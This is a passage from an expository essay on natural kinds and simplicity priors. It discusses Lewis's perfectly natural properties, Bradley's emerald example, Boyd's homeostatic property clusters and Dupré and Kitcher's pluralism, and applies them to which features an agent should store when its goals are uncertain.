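Philosophers have a parallel debate about *natural kinds*, groups such as gold or tigers that seem to reflect divisions in the world and not just our habits of sorting. They disagree about whether some groupings are privileged regardless of what anyone wants.

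David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that a small number of properties are perfectly natural, regardless of our interests. The best candidates are properties in fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Bradley proposes giving higher starting probabilities to hypotheses that have shorter descriptions in terms of perfectly natural properties.

He illustrates the effect of such a preference with two emeralds, each green or blue. If all four combinations are equally likely, seeing that one emerald is green leaves the chance that the other is green at 1/2. If we instead give 1/3 to each combination with matching colours and 1/6 to each of the others, the chance rises to 2/3, so we can learn from experience. In a language with words like "grue" in place of "green", the same preference would favour mismatched colours, and the chance would fall to 1/3. Lewis's natural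 properties are supposed to rule out that language.

Bradley contrasts this with a proposal by Carnap that admits only concepts tied to a sense, such as colours for sight. Bradley objects that aliens with different senses would then start from different probabilities, and that a person who grew infrared receptors would have to revise theirs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that we need a privileged language to make sense of simplicity. He finds Lewis's properties tempting, but is undecided about whether they provide it.

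Lewis's view, applied to goals, would give us a simplicity prior with the language already fixed. It would separate colour from parity, assuming that parity takes longer to define in physical terms. But it could give more weight to alien goals than to human ones, because "bring as many electrons together as possible" has a fairly short description in terms of fundamental physics, while "get something to eat" has an extremely long one. Bradley's argument is also about which hypotheses are likely to be true, and a property can be fundamental even if no agent has goals that involve it.

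In *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999), Richard Boyd described higher-level kinds, such as species, as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. Tigers share stripes, teeth and hunting habits because they share ancestors and breed with each other. Knowing that an animal is a tiger lets us predict much else about it, which is useful for many purposes.

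The four-object world contains no clusters, because every combination is equally common. Suppose instead that the factory makes equal numbers of big and small objects, and paints nine in ten big ones red and nine in ten small ones blue. An agent that stores the size can now guess the colour correctly 90% of the time. It can also guess the parity correctly 90% of the time, by always saying that the digits match. With equal weights on the three goals, storing the size or the colour has an average payoff of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for storing parity.

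The cluster makes the choice of weights matter less, though it doesn't determine what they should be. If size and colour split the rest of the weight equally, storing parity gives a higher average payoff than storing size only when parity has more than 82% of the total. Without the cluster, the threshold would be a third. An agent that knows it will have to guess the parity should still store it, but gains 10 percentage points by doing so, instead of the 50 it would gain without the cluster. If Boyd is right about what kinds are, we may not need a privileged measure, because the same abstractions will do well under a wide range of measures.

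John Dupré and Philip Kitcher give our interests a larger role in classification. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), Dupré argued that there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things, and no single correct one. For example, botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping that doesn't help cooks. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher compared scientific classifications to maps, which show what matters to the people who use them. On this view, we can't say which distribution over goals is privileged without first specifying a purpose.

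Some classifications are still better than others, because once we know what the cook wants, facts about onions determine which groupings will help. The disagreement with Boyd is also partly empirical. If the properties that cooks, botanists and farmers care about usually came in the same clusters, one classification would serve nearly all of them, even if none of their goals were privileged. If the clusters overlap in many different ways, as Dupré thinks they do in biology, agents with different goals will have good reasons to sort the same things differently.
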